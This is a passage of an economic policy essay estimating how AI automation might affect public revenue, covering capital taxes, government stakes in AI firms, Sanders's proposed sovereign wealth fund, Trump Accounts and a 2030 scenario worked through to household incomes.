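A country that taxes capital alone may lose much of it. Trammell and Patel expect full automation to make this problem worse. Factories rarely move, but investors can put new money elsewhere, and fast growth means that new capital soon outweighs old. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and one raises its tax. If all returns then go to the other country and nothing wears out, the time until the lower-tax country has twice as much capital is:

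| Annual return | Time |
|---|---|
| 5% | 8.3 years |
| 30% | 1.5 years |
| 100% | 7 months |

Equipment that wears out quickly speeds this up further. Advanced computer chips lose about 30% of their value a year, compared with 5–10% for capital generally under an older rule of thumb. Robot factories also would not need skilled workers nearby, so investors could build them in almost any country, and perhaps eventually in international waters or space.

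Governments have sometimes succeeded against tax havens. In 2010 the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments from America unless they reported their American customers, which led Switzerland to give up its banking secrecy. But today's havens have small economies. In a fully automated world, the country with the lowest taxes might attract so much capital that it outgrew the countries trying to punish it. Trammell and Patel hope that AI could help governments monitor a tax agreement, though they call this hope tenuous.

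Consumption taxes lose less revenue to relocation than capital taxes do, because people care more about where they live than where their investments are. A projection for one country should therefore use a lower capital tax rate than a projection for the world, or explicitly assume an international tax agreement.

### The political power of owners

All these calculations assume that a government can pass and collect the tax. Trammell and Patel think redistribution could become easier if democracy survives, because governments would no longer need to reward hard work and people tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages. But the owners of capital could use their money to influence laws or the direction of technology. A ruling group with a robotic army would also need much less public support.

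Workers have had influence partly because the economy needed them. Trammell and Patel suggest that ordinary people could still have bargaining power if many of them could cause serious damage, for example with biological weapons. In a comment on their essay, a reader who has written about humans gradually losing power finds this unconvincing, because such weapons threaten people more than a state that runs on machines, and a government would have good reason to take that power away. The reader's objection seems stronger, since a threat of mass violence is a poor basis for a stable tax system.

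A projection should therefore include a case in which owners block every new tax. If 90% of US income went to capital and was taxed at the 15% rate that Dynan and colleagues estimate for AI income, federal taxes on capital would raise 13.5% of national income.

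## Estimating what public ownership would bring in

Even if owners blocked every new tax, a government that already held shares in their companies would receive more of the profits than one that didn't. It would get its part of any dividends. If the companies reinvested their profits instead, the government would get no cash that year, but its shares should become more valuable.

This income comes on top of taxes. At the rates Dynan and colleagues use for existing assets, the US government already collects about $28 of every $100 of a company's profit, including $21 in corporate tax. Owning 5% of the company would raise the total to about $32, and owning half would raise it to $64. The increases are smaller than 5% and 50% of profit because shareholders are paid after corporate tax and the government gains nothing by taxing the income from its own shares.

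### How a stake differs from a tax

OpenAI shows the difference in timing. It had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, so a tax on profit would have collected nothing. Yet investors valued the company at $1.25 trillion in November (Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026)), which would have made a 5% stake worth $62.5 billion. To spend any of that, the government would have had to sell shares in a company that has postponed its stock market listing.

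A stake also carries more risk. Share prices rise and fall with investors' optimism, even when profits haven't changed. A government that received its shares for free can still lose income that households have come to rely on.

Owning shares usually gives a government votes in the company, which a tax does not. But unlike a tax rate, the government's share of profits can be diluted when the company issues new shares. Before OpenAI's funding round in March, the company was worth $730 billion. Investors added $122 billion and received 14% of the enlarged company, so an existing 5% stake became 4.3%. The stake was still worth $36.5 billion, because the company now had the investors' cash, but it carried a smaller claim on all later profits.

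Governments can also collect a tax in shares. LPE Project's *What a tax on AI can teach the left* cites a 1929 Supreme Court decision that let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to restore its oyster beds. Under the article's proposal, AI companies would pay in newly issued shares, which would go into a public trust. A company could pay such a tax even if it had no spare cash.

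### Funds, windfall clauses and capital accounts

There are several ways to hold or promise a share of AI profits for the public:

| Arrangement | Who owns the assets | Who decides how to use the income | Part of the public share of GDP? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public wealth fund | The government | Lawmakers or the fund's managers | Yes |
| Windfall clause | The company, until it pays | Whoever the promise names, often the company | Only if it pays a public body |
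| Capital accounts | Individuals | Each account holder | No, the income is private |

A windfall clause is a firm's advance promise to give away part of very large profits. A company might promise 10% of its annual profit above $100 billion. It would pay $20 billion on a profit of $300 billion and nothing on a profit of $80 billion. Such a promise costs little while large profits seem unlikely, so it is easiest to obtain early. But a company that reinvested heavily could report little profit and owe little.

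Anthropic announced something similar in October. Its Public Benefit Fund would start with 5% of the company's shares, and the board could add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026). The fund's eventual size would depend on how those rises are measured. Suppose the company's value reached ten times the baseline. If each step were 50% above the previous one, the company would pass five steps and the fund could reach 15%. If each step were half of the original baseline, it would pass 18 steps and the fund could reach 41%.

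The board can also choose to add nothing. Before the company's listing, IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's 'Public Good' Share Pledge* (2026) valued the first 5% at $75–100 billion. Anthropic would own the fund and choose who benefits, so forecasters should count the fund as private giving.

Capital accounts give each person assets of their own. In *Universal Basic Capital*, Berggruen and Gardels argue that everyone should have an ownership stake if work stops being a reliable way to share prosperity. The United States already has a limited version in Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children. The Treasury deposits $1,000 for each child born from 2025 to 2028, and relatives and others can contribute up to $5,000 a year, according to Business Today's *Trump Accounts hit $1 billion in family and friend contributions*.

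After 18 years, the Treasury's $1,000 would grow to about $2,400 at a 5% annual return and $112,000 at 30%. But a family that also added $5,000 at the end of each of the first 17 years would have about $138,000 even at 5%. Optional contributions can make ownership more unequal among children, even though every eligible child gets the same $1,000.

Korinek and Lockwood recommend all these arrangements as preparation for transformative AI because they work like insurance. If AI stalls, the shares bring in little, but wages still support people and the tax system. If AI replaces most workers, revenue from wage taxes collapses just as the shares become valuable. A government does not need to predict which will happen, but it does have to acquire the shares before the outcome is widely known, because afterwards the price will reflect it.

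At the European tax rates discussed earlier, a fall in labor's share of income from 60% to 10% would cost the government about 17% of GDP in labor taxes. Capital's share would then be 90%, so to insure fully against that loss, a public fund would have to own about 19% of all capital and spend all the income from it. A fund with 5% of all capital would receive 4.5% of GDP.

### The American proposals of 2026

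The largest proposal is Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (U.S. Senate). It would apply to companies with more than $200 million in yearly sales from AI services, large data centers, AI chips or advanced robots. Each would issue enough new shares to give the Treasury half of the company. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* gives the example of a firm with 100 shares, which would issue another 100, reducing the existing owners' stake to 50%. Companies with other businesses would have to separate them from their AI business within 90 days.

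The levy is described as one-time, but whenever a company later issued shares to investors or employees, it would have to give the fund an equal number. Seven commissioners would manage the fund and choose its representatives on company boards. Those representatives could put worker welfare, safety, competition and the environment ahead of the company's financial interests.

In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at current valuations. It could pay out 5% of its average value each year, which comes to $350 billion, or just over $1,000 per person.

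The source of the cash is unclear. The bill bars payouts that would require the fund to sell shares, which leaves dividends as the main source. Because private investors would own the other half of each company, the companies would have to pay $700 billion in dividends for the fund to receive $350 billion. That is nearly as much as the five largest technology investors plan to spend on data centers and other equipment in 2026. The bill also counts unlisted companies at estimated values, so a company like OpenAI would increase the authorized payout while contributing no cash to it.

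Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill in June as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The bill will lapse if it is not enacted before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

OpenAI had already proposed a Public Wealth Fund in April, and Gardels quotes the main passage in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*. The fund would hold diversified, long-term assets, including AI companies and businesses that use AI, and could pay returns directly to citizens. The proposal leaves open how to finance the fund. OpenAI describes its ideas as "early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), and has since awarded grants to 14 outside projects that build on them.

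OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, once suggested that companies above a certain size pay 2.5% of their market value each year in shares to a fund. If the fund never sold any, it would own 22% of each company after ten years and half after about 27.

Fortune (2026) reports that Altman had also been discussing a government stake privately with officials before Sanders made his proposal public. In June, industry supporters were talking about stakes of 1–5%, and President Trump said a public share in AI companies would be "a beautiful thing" (Axios' *Trump: U.S. stake in AI giants "could be a beautiful thing"* (2026)). In July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had offered a 5% stake. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) adds that the talks were still very preliminary and that OpenAI wanted other companies to give similar stakes.

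Executives at Microsoft and Meta were unenthusiastic about a government stake, according to Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of potential AI stakes*. A source told Reuters that Anthropic and the administration had not discussed one (The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Trump administration deny discussing a government stake*). The administration does not appear to have agreed on a stake with any of these companies by early December.

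At OpenAI's November valuation, a 1% stake would be worth $12.5 billion and a 5% stake $62.5 billion. An annual payout of 4% on the larger stake would be $2.5 billion, or about $7 per American. The offer could be worthwhile for OpenAI if it made the government more sympathetic. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that the labs may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty making a profit.

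Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, emphasizes taxes more. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes that if AI permanently reduces the demand for workers, taxes on relevant companies or higher capital gains taxes could pay for a basic income. He mentions universal capital accounts as another option. The company's accompanying framework, also called *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would expand the existing accounts now and let them hold stakes in AI companies as well as index funds. It includes sovereign wealth funds only as an option for a future with unprecedented unemployment.

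Voluntary gifts to Trump Accounts have moved fastest. The Treasury began allowing donations of stock in September, and total deposits have passed $9 billion, Business Today reports. On November 30, SpaceX and Elon Musk promised two shares to every active account (Revell 2026, *Trump Accounts explained*). One day after Anthropic's $93.5 billion share sale, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that an Anthropic founder would make a large gift (CNA, *Anthropic founder to make large gift to Trump accounts, Bessent says*). These gifts depend on what a few donors decide, so they are a weak basis for projecting income.

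| Proposal | Who would hold the assets | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | A federal fund | Not passed, and about to lapse |
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | A national fund | An idea without a source of money |
| Government stake in OpenAI | A federal fund or children's accounts | No announced agreement |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | A company that Anthropic owns | Announced, subject to shareholders' approval |
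| Trump Accounts | Individual children | Operating |

### What a $7 trillion fund would pay

A fund's yearly contribution to the public share of GDP is

payout rate × value of the fund / GDP

With a 4% payout, a $7 trillion fund would provide $280 billion a year. That is 0.9% of US GDP (about $31.5 trillion), or roughly $800 for each of the country's 342 million people.

The percentage rises only if the shares grow faster than the economy. This table shows the payout after ten years, with the payout rate still at 4% and no change in population or the general price level. Share growth means the rise in the fund's value after making its payments:

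| Annual share growth | Annual GDP growth | Yearly payout | Percentage of GDP | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3% | $376 billion | 0.9% | $1,100 |
| 10% | 3% | $726 billion | 1.7% | $2,100 |
| 30% | 10% | $3.9 trillion | 4.7% | $11,300 |
| 30% | 30% | $3.9 trillion | 0.9% | $11,300 |
| Shares halve and stay there | 3% | $140 billion | 0.3% | $400 |

In the fourth row, the payout per person is about 14 times what it was at the start, although it is still the same percentage of GDP.

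The trend in the third row cannot continue for long. After 20 years, the companies would be worth more than 12 times GDP, and a 4% payout to all their shareholders, public and private, would equal half of GDP. Anyone making a projection should therefore check that the companies' projected profits fit within capital's total share of income.

The fund's return also depends on what investors expect at the start. If they already expect AI to be very profitable, today's share prices reflect those profits, and the fund may earn only an ordinary return even if AI companies succeed. The fund gains most when AI companies do better than the market expected.

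The payout rate also affects how fast the fund grows. If the shares return 7% a year including dividends and the fund pays out 4%, its value grows by 3% a year. If it pays out 5%, as in Sanders's bill, its value grows by only 2%, so the fund would slowly shrink relative to an economy growing by 3%.

A fund's yearly payout should be compared with yearly GDP or government spending, because its total value can be spent only once, while GDP and tax revenue come in every year. People often use the total value instead. The fund's $7 trillion is 22% of US GDP and almost as much as all levels of American government collect in taxes in a year, but its $280 billion payout equals less than 4% of that tax revenue. The title of Reason's *Bernie Sanders proposes AI tax to give everyone 1000 a month* (2026) has a related problem, because paying every American $1,000 a month would use up 59% of the fund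 in the first year.

The fund would equal about 4% of US household wealth, well below the 19% of all capital that would replace lost labor taxes in the European example.

### Where the comparison with oil fails

Sanders cites Norway and Alaska as precedents. Norway invests the state's oil and gas income in companies and other assets abroad, and its budget rule limits spending to about 3% of the fund a year. At that rate, a $7 trillion American fund would pay about $610 per person a year.

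The Alaska Permanent Fund, which also began with oil money, sends a yearly payment to residents. The Senate bill lists the recent amounts:

| 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,284 | $1,312 | $1,702 | $1,000 |

Alaska's lawmakers decide how much to send to residents and how much to use for public services, so a large fund does not guarantee a large dividend. The state's fund has over $89 billion (the summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*), or roughly $120,000 per resident, nearly six times what Sanders's fund would hold for each American. The 2025 payment was less than 1% of that per-resident amount. The payment also varies from year to year, and was 60% lower in 2023 than in 2022.

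These examples show that governments can run large investment funds for decades and pay out a modest part each year. They are weaker evidence for taking half of AI companies. Oil was in the ground before any company arrived, and high taxes on it mostly take economic rent. AI companies' assets are largely chips, software and data centers, which people build only if they expect a return.

The response in Sanders's bill is that AI is a public resource because companies trained it on humanity's books, art, code and conversations. This is a reasonable argument for giving the public some share, but it does not show that the share should be half. The training data is worth much less without the investment, and the levy would also fall on chipmakers and robot manufacturers that may have used little of that data.

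Oil funds also reduce risk by exchanging oil for many other assets. A fund that held only shares in AI companies would concentrate risk, as Norway's fund would have if it had invested its oil money in more oil. OpenAI's proposal for a diversified fund is closer to the Norwegian model.

### Weaker incentives to invest

An unexpected levy on existing shares leaves the incentive to invest intact only if investors believe it will never happen again. Korinek and Lockwood consider such a levy impractical, because a government that has taken shares once cannot easily convince investors that it won't do it again. Sanders's bill would keep applying the levy to new companies as each reached $200 million in AI sales, so their founders would know in advance that they would lose half their shares.

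The rule for later share sales could do more damage. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion, with private investors and the fund each owning half. The company sells new shares to pay for a $10 billion data center and must give the fund an equal number for free. If the data center turns out to be worth $12 billion, the company is worth $112 billion and the private half is worth $56 billion. But $10 billion of that belongs to the new investors, which leaves the original private owners with $46 billion instead of $50 billion. They break even only if the data center is worth $20 billion, twice what it cost.

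Companies could avoid this by borrowing or reinvesting profits. An established chipmaker could do so easily, but a young company that loses money would struggle to, so the rule would probably favor the largest firms. It would also lower share prices from the start. If the bill cut the companies' total value by 30%, the fund would begin with $4.9 trillion, and a 4% payout would be about $570 per person.

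A small voluntary stake without this rule would have much less effect on investment. A government could also buy shares at market prices using taxes or borrowed money. Investors would then lose nothing directly, but the public would gain only the shares' return minus the cost of the money.

### The state as owner and regulator

A government that owns shares in AI companies loses money when it restricts them. If a safety rule lowered the companies' value by 10%, Sanders's fund would lose $700 billion, and a 5% stake in OpenAI would lose about $6 billion. Axios points out in *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) that even a small stake gives the government a financial reason to help the companies grow.

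Sanders instead wants public votes to make it possible to slow AI down. His bill partly protects this by letting board members put safety ahead of profit. But using that power would reduce the payments to households, and voters who rely on the payments might object. A forecast that assumes strict control should not also assume that shares will gain value as they would in an unrestricted industry.

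American Action Forum worries more about favoritism. Companies might use a government director to win contracts or obtain rules that keep out competitors. Public representatives with the same instructions would also sit on the boards of rival firms. The bill forbids the fund from coordinating competitors, but it would be hard to tell coordination from several directors following the same mandate.

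Non-voting shares would limit political interference in company decisions, and independent managers could keep officials from choosing investments. Even with both measures, the government would have an interest in high share prices. A broad fund weakens that interest because a loss at one AI company has less effect on the fund's total value, and because rules that prevent harm to other businesses protect its other holdings.

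### Gains that AI companies don't keep

As with the railroads, most of the gains from AI may go to the businesses that use it or to their customers, and a fund that owns only AI companies would miss those gains.

To see how this affects a fund, suppose $7 trillion is either all in AI companies or spread over the whole market, with one fifth in AI companies. The growth figures are invented:

| What happens | Fund with only AI companies | Fund with the whole market |
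|---|---|---|
| AI companies become ten times as valuable and others double | $70 trillion | $25 trillion |
| AI companies lose half their value and others quadruple | $3.5 trillion | $23 trillion |

The narrow fund pays more if the present leaders keep the gains, but it fails as insurance if AI replaces workers and somebody else gets the profits. The broad fund does well in both cases. It would still miss new companies that stayed private unless it could invest in them early. A national fund holding only domestic shares would also miss successful foreign companies.

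A public fund does not receive gains that go to consumers as lower prices. Consumers benefit directly, but someone who has lost their wages may still be unable to afford the goods. A consumption tax can raise revenue whichever companies make the goods, whereas shares in AI companies bring in money only if those companies do well.

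## Working one scenario through from GDP to household income

In September 2026 Korinek and colleagues published three scenarios for the US economy, with figures for output, wages and profits at the start of 2030. The scenarios don't include tax revenue or household incomes. Calculating these requires a tax ratio, a population figure, and care in excluding the parts of GDP that are nobody's income.

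### From tasks to GDP

The model treats each job as a bundle of tasks and each task as many separate pieces of work. Reviewing contracts is one task, for example, and AI might review some of the contracts while lawyers review the rest. AI affects only office and professional work, which employs 62% of workers. Most of the difference between the scenarios comes from five inputs:

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
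|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all human tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of the work in those tasks done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work that replaces a person instead of helping one | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Result: GDP compared with no AI** | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
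| **Result: labor's share of income** | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

The effect on total factor productivity is roughly

labor share × share of tasks affected × share of that work done with AI × gain

where the gain is a natural logarithm. In the extreme case this is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 14.4%, and the exact solution is 13.4%. Acemoglu's estimate uses the same method with much smaller inputs. Most of the remaining GDP growth comes from investment. Automation makes capital more profitable, so by 2030 the economy has 56% more of it than it would have had without AI. Higher unemployment offsets some of the gain.

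Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the web page that accompanies the report, shows GDP reaching $34.1 trillion, $36.3 trillion or $44.4 trillion in 2025 dollars. Brown (2026), in *How AI might reshape the economy*, puts it at $33.56 trillion without AI.

The largest number has been repeated most widely. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark cited it at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and World Bank in October, but Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* points out that it is not a prediction. Korinek and colleagues don't assign a probability to any scenario. When they ran the model using answers from their survey of American adults, the median result was close to the substantial case, with GDP 8.6% higher than without AI.

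The model leaves out advances in robotics, which is the main reason it stops at 2030. It also omits government responses, recessions, financial crises and catastrophic risks. Better research adds very little to growth in the model because new ideas do not help automate more work. Anthropic reports that some economists who reviewed a draft thought the extreme case was more of a thought experiment than a scenario, and that more than one thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

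### Where the extra $10.9 trillion goes

In the extreme case, workers receive 45.2% of $44.4 trillion, or $20.1 trillion. Without AI they would receive 60% of $33.56 trillion, which is also $20.1 trillion. Korinek and colleagues add up wages directly and get a rise of 0.5%. Essentially all of the extra $10.9 trillion is therefore capital income, which is $24.4 trillion instead of $13.4 trillion.

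Much of that money is not available to spend. The model assumes that 5% of capital wears out each year and that investors would earn 6.5% after wear if there were no AI. These figures imply a capital stock of about $117 trillion without AI and $182 trillion in the extreme case, where the return rises to 8.3%. The extra capital income then divides into three parts:

| Part of the extra capital income | Amount per year |
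|---|---|
| Replacing additional worn-out capital | $3.3 trillion |
| Return on the additional capital | $5.5 trillion |
| Higher return on capital that would have existed anyway | $2.2 trillion |

Only the last part is a windfall for existing owners. A household with $1 million of capital would earn about $83,000 a year on it, up from $65,000. The $5.5 trillion goes to whoever pays for the additional capital, and in the model some of those investors can be foreign. If all of them were, most of the extra GDP left after depreciation would go to people abroad, except for what the United States collected in tax.

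The amount of new capital required is also a reason to doubt the $44.4 trillion. The economy would need about $66 trillion more capital than it would without AI, roughly twice its 2026 output, and nearly all of the difference between the scenarios arises after 2027. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they assume more investment than five years of saving at historical rates would provide, but argue that computing equipment takes only a year or two to build and that investors worldwide can finance it. Falling chip prices might also help, but the model does not separate chips from other capital. GDP in 2030 could easily be lower than projected even if AI were as capable as the extreme case assumes.

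### The public share per person

American governments collected taxes worth 25.6% of GDP in 2024, according to the OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025). At that ratio, a GDP of $44.4 trillion would yield $11.4 trillion in taxes, compared with $8.6 trillion in the economy without AI.

Today's tax rules would probably bring in less, because total wages don't change. If the government collected 15% of the extra capital income after depreciation, the federal rate that Dynan and colleagues estimate for income from AI, it would gain about $1.1 trillion. Total revenue would then be $9.7 trillion, or 22% of GDP. Ireland's tax-to-GDP ratio similarly fell from 27.7% in 2010 to 21.7% in 2024, which the OECD attributes largely to an exceptional jump in GDP in 2015.

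For a higher case, the United States could raise its ratio to the OECD average of 34.1%.

The Congressional Budget Office expects the population to grow by about 0.3% a year from 349 million in 2026 (CBO's *The Demographic Outlook* (2026)), which gives about 353 million at the start of 2030. Dividing revenue by population gives:

| | Public revenue | Per person | Increase per person due to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
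| No AI, 25.6% of GDP | $8.6 trillion | $24,300 | |
| Extreme case, 22% | $9.8 trillion | $27,700 | $3,400 |
| Extreme case, 25.6% | $11.4 trillion | $32,200 | $7,900 |
| Extreme case, 34.1% | $15.2 trillion | $42,900 | $18,600 |

Using the starting population of 343.5 million from Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Demographic, Economic, and Conventional Budget Outlook, 2026-2056* (2026) would raise these amounts by less than 2%. Sanders's proposed fund would add only about $800 per person.

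Most of this money already goes to things like schools, pensions and defense. The last column is closer to what a government could give out as new payments, but even that figure assumes existing services cost no more than they would have without AI.

The economy could afford to compensate office and professional workers for their lost pay, but the government would have to raise taxes or cut other spending to do it. That is more modest than Clark's claim to NPR that growth this fast would give policymakers options that are "unimaginable today" (NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026)). These workers as a group lose 31% of their pay, and Korinek and colleagues calculate that making up the loss would take about 9% of GDP, or $4 trillion a year. The government would collect an extra $2.8 trillion if revenue stayed at today's share of GDP, but only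 $1.2 trillion if that share fell to 22%. At the OECD average, it would collect an extra $6.6 trillion, which would cover the loss.

### What different households receive

An average can now be turned into a household's income. Take a household that owns no capital and would have earned average wages without AI, or $57,000 for each member, children included. Suppose that all income is taxed at the same rate t, and that everyone benefits equally from public spending. The household's income per member, counting public services at their cost, is

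(1 − t) × wages per member + t × GDP per person

With t at 25.6%, the result depends heavily on what kind of work the household does:

| Household without capital | Wages compared with no AI | Income per member |
|---|---|---|
| Any average household, no AI | | $66,800 |
| Extreme case, average for all workers | −0.3% | $74,600 |
| Extreme case, office workers who keep their jobs | −11.5% | $69,800 |
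| Extreme case, office workers who all lose their jobs | −100% | $32,200 |
| Extreme case, workers in other jobs, such as electricians | +33.6% | $88,900 |

In this scenario, GDP per person rises by 32%, but the average household that owns no capital is only 12% better off, and all of that gain comes through the public budget. Office workers who keep their jobs take home less pay, but they are slightly better off overall if they value the additional public spending at what it costs. Nearly 18% of office and professional workers are unemployed.

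The electricians' gain depends on the scenario leaving out robots. Their wages rise because AI makes office work cheap while physical work stays scarce, so capable robots could reverse the result. Higher wages also make some public services more expensive. Home care workers are in the same group as electricians, so their pay rises by 33.6%, slightly more than the 32.4% rise in public revenue if taxes stay the same share of GDP. A government that spent the same fraction of its budget on home care would get no more hours of care than without AI.

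### A small share of a much larger economy

Even the extreme case falls well short of explosive growth, since output is growing by about 15% a year in 2030. Suppose instead that the US economy grew by 30% a year for ten years, starting from its 2026 size of about $31 trillion. It would then be 13.8 times as large. The share of the later GDP that equals today's public revenue is

today's public share / growth in GDP = 25.6% / 13.8 = 1.9%

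Slower growth requires a much larger share:

| Annual growth for ten years | GDP compared with today | Share equal to today's public revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.3 times | 19% |
| 10% | 2.6 times | 9.9% |
| 15% | 4.0 times | 6.3% |
| 30% | 13.8 times | 1.9% |

The comparison holds only for measured real GDP, which averages together goods whose prices change at very different rates. Suppose labor's share falls from 60% to 10% because only services performed by people still pay wages. With GDP 13.8 times as large and the same number of workers, the average wage would be 2.3 times as high. A budget that pays for a million caregivers today would pay for only about 435,000, although it would buy far more computing or furniture. A government that mostly provides human care would need well over 1.9% of GDP to maintain its services, while one that could use robots might need less.

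Relative standing changes even more. An equal share of today's public revenue is about $22,700 per person, roughly a quarter of GDP per person. After ten years of 30% growth, GDP per person would be about $1.2 million, and someone still living on $22,700 would have less than 2% of that. They might eat well and have excellent medical care, but others would outbid them for a house in a popular neighborhood or an hour of a sought-after teacher's time. Korinek and Lockwood note that the usual measures of social welfare give weight to relative inequality. By those measures, a fall in public revenue as a share of GDP would be a reason to look for new revenue, even if the amount collected kept rising.

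If the government instead kept collecting 25.6% of GDP, the public share would be worth about $300,000 per person.

### Which assumption matters most

For 2030, the most important economy-wide assumption is how easily the country can add capital. Korinek and colleagues reran the extreme case with a much less responsive supply of capital. GDP was 21% above the no-AI level instead of 32%, and labor's share fell to 41.2%. The average household without capital would have $64,900 per member, less than it would have had without AI. Even this version requires $39 trillion of additional capital, so worse outcomes are possible. With unlimited capital at the old rate of return, GDP would be 43% higher than without AI, and the same household would have $84,600 per member.

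Losing a job matters more than any of these differences for the people it happens to. Under explosive growth, if wages disappear, the public share determines almost everything for households without capital. The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the others as in the extreme case, except in the last row:

| Assumption | Range | Income per person without capital |
|---|---|---|
| AI's abilities and use | Modest to extreme scenario | $67,400 to $74,600 |
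| Taxes as a share of GDP | 22% to 34.1% | $72,100 to $80,400 |
| Supply of capital | Hard to expand to unlimited | $64,900 to $84,600 |
| Office workers' jobs | All lost to all kept, within one household | $32,200 to $69,800 |
| Public share after ten years of 30% growth, with no wages | 2% to 25.6% of GDP | $24,000 to $304,000 |
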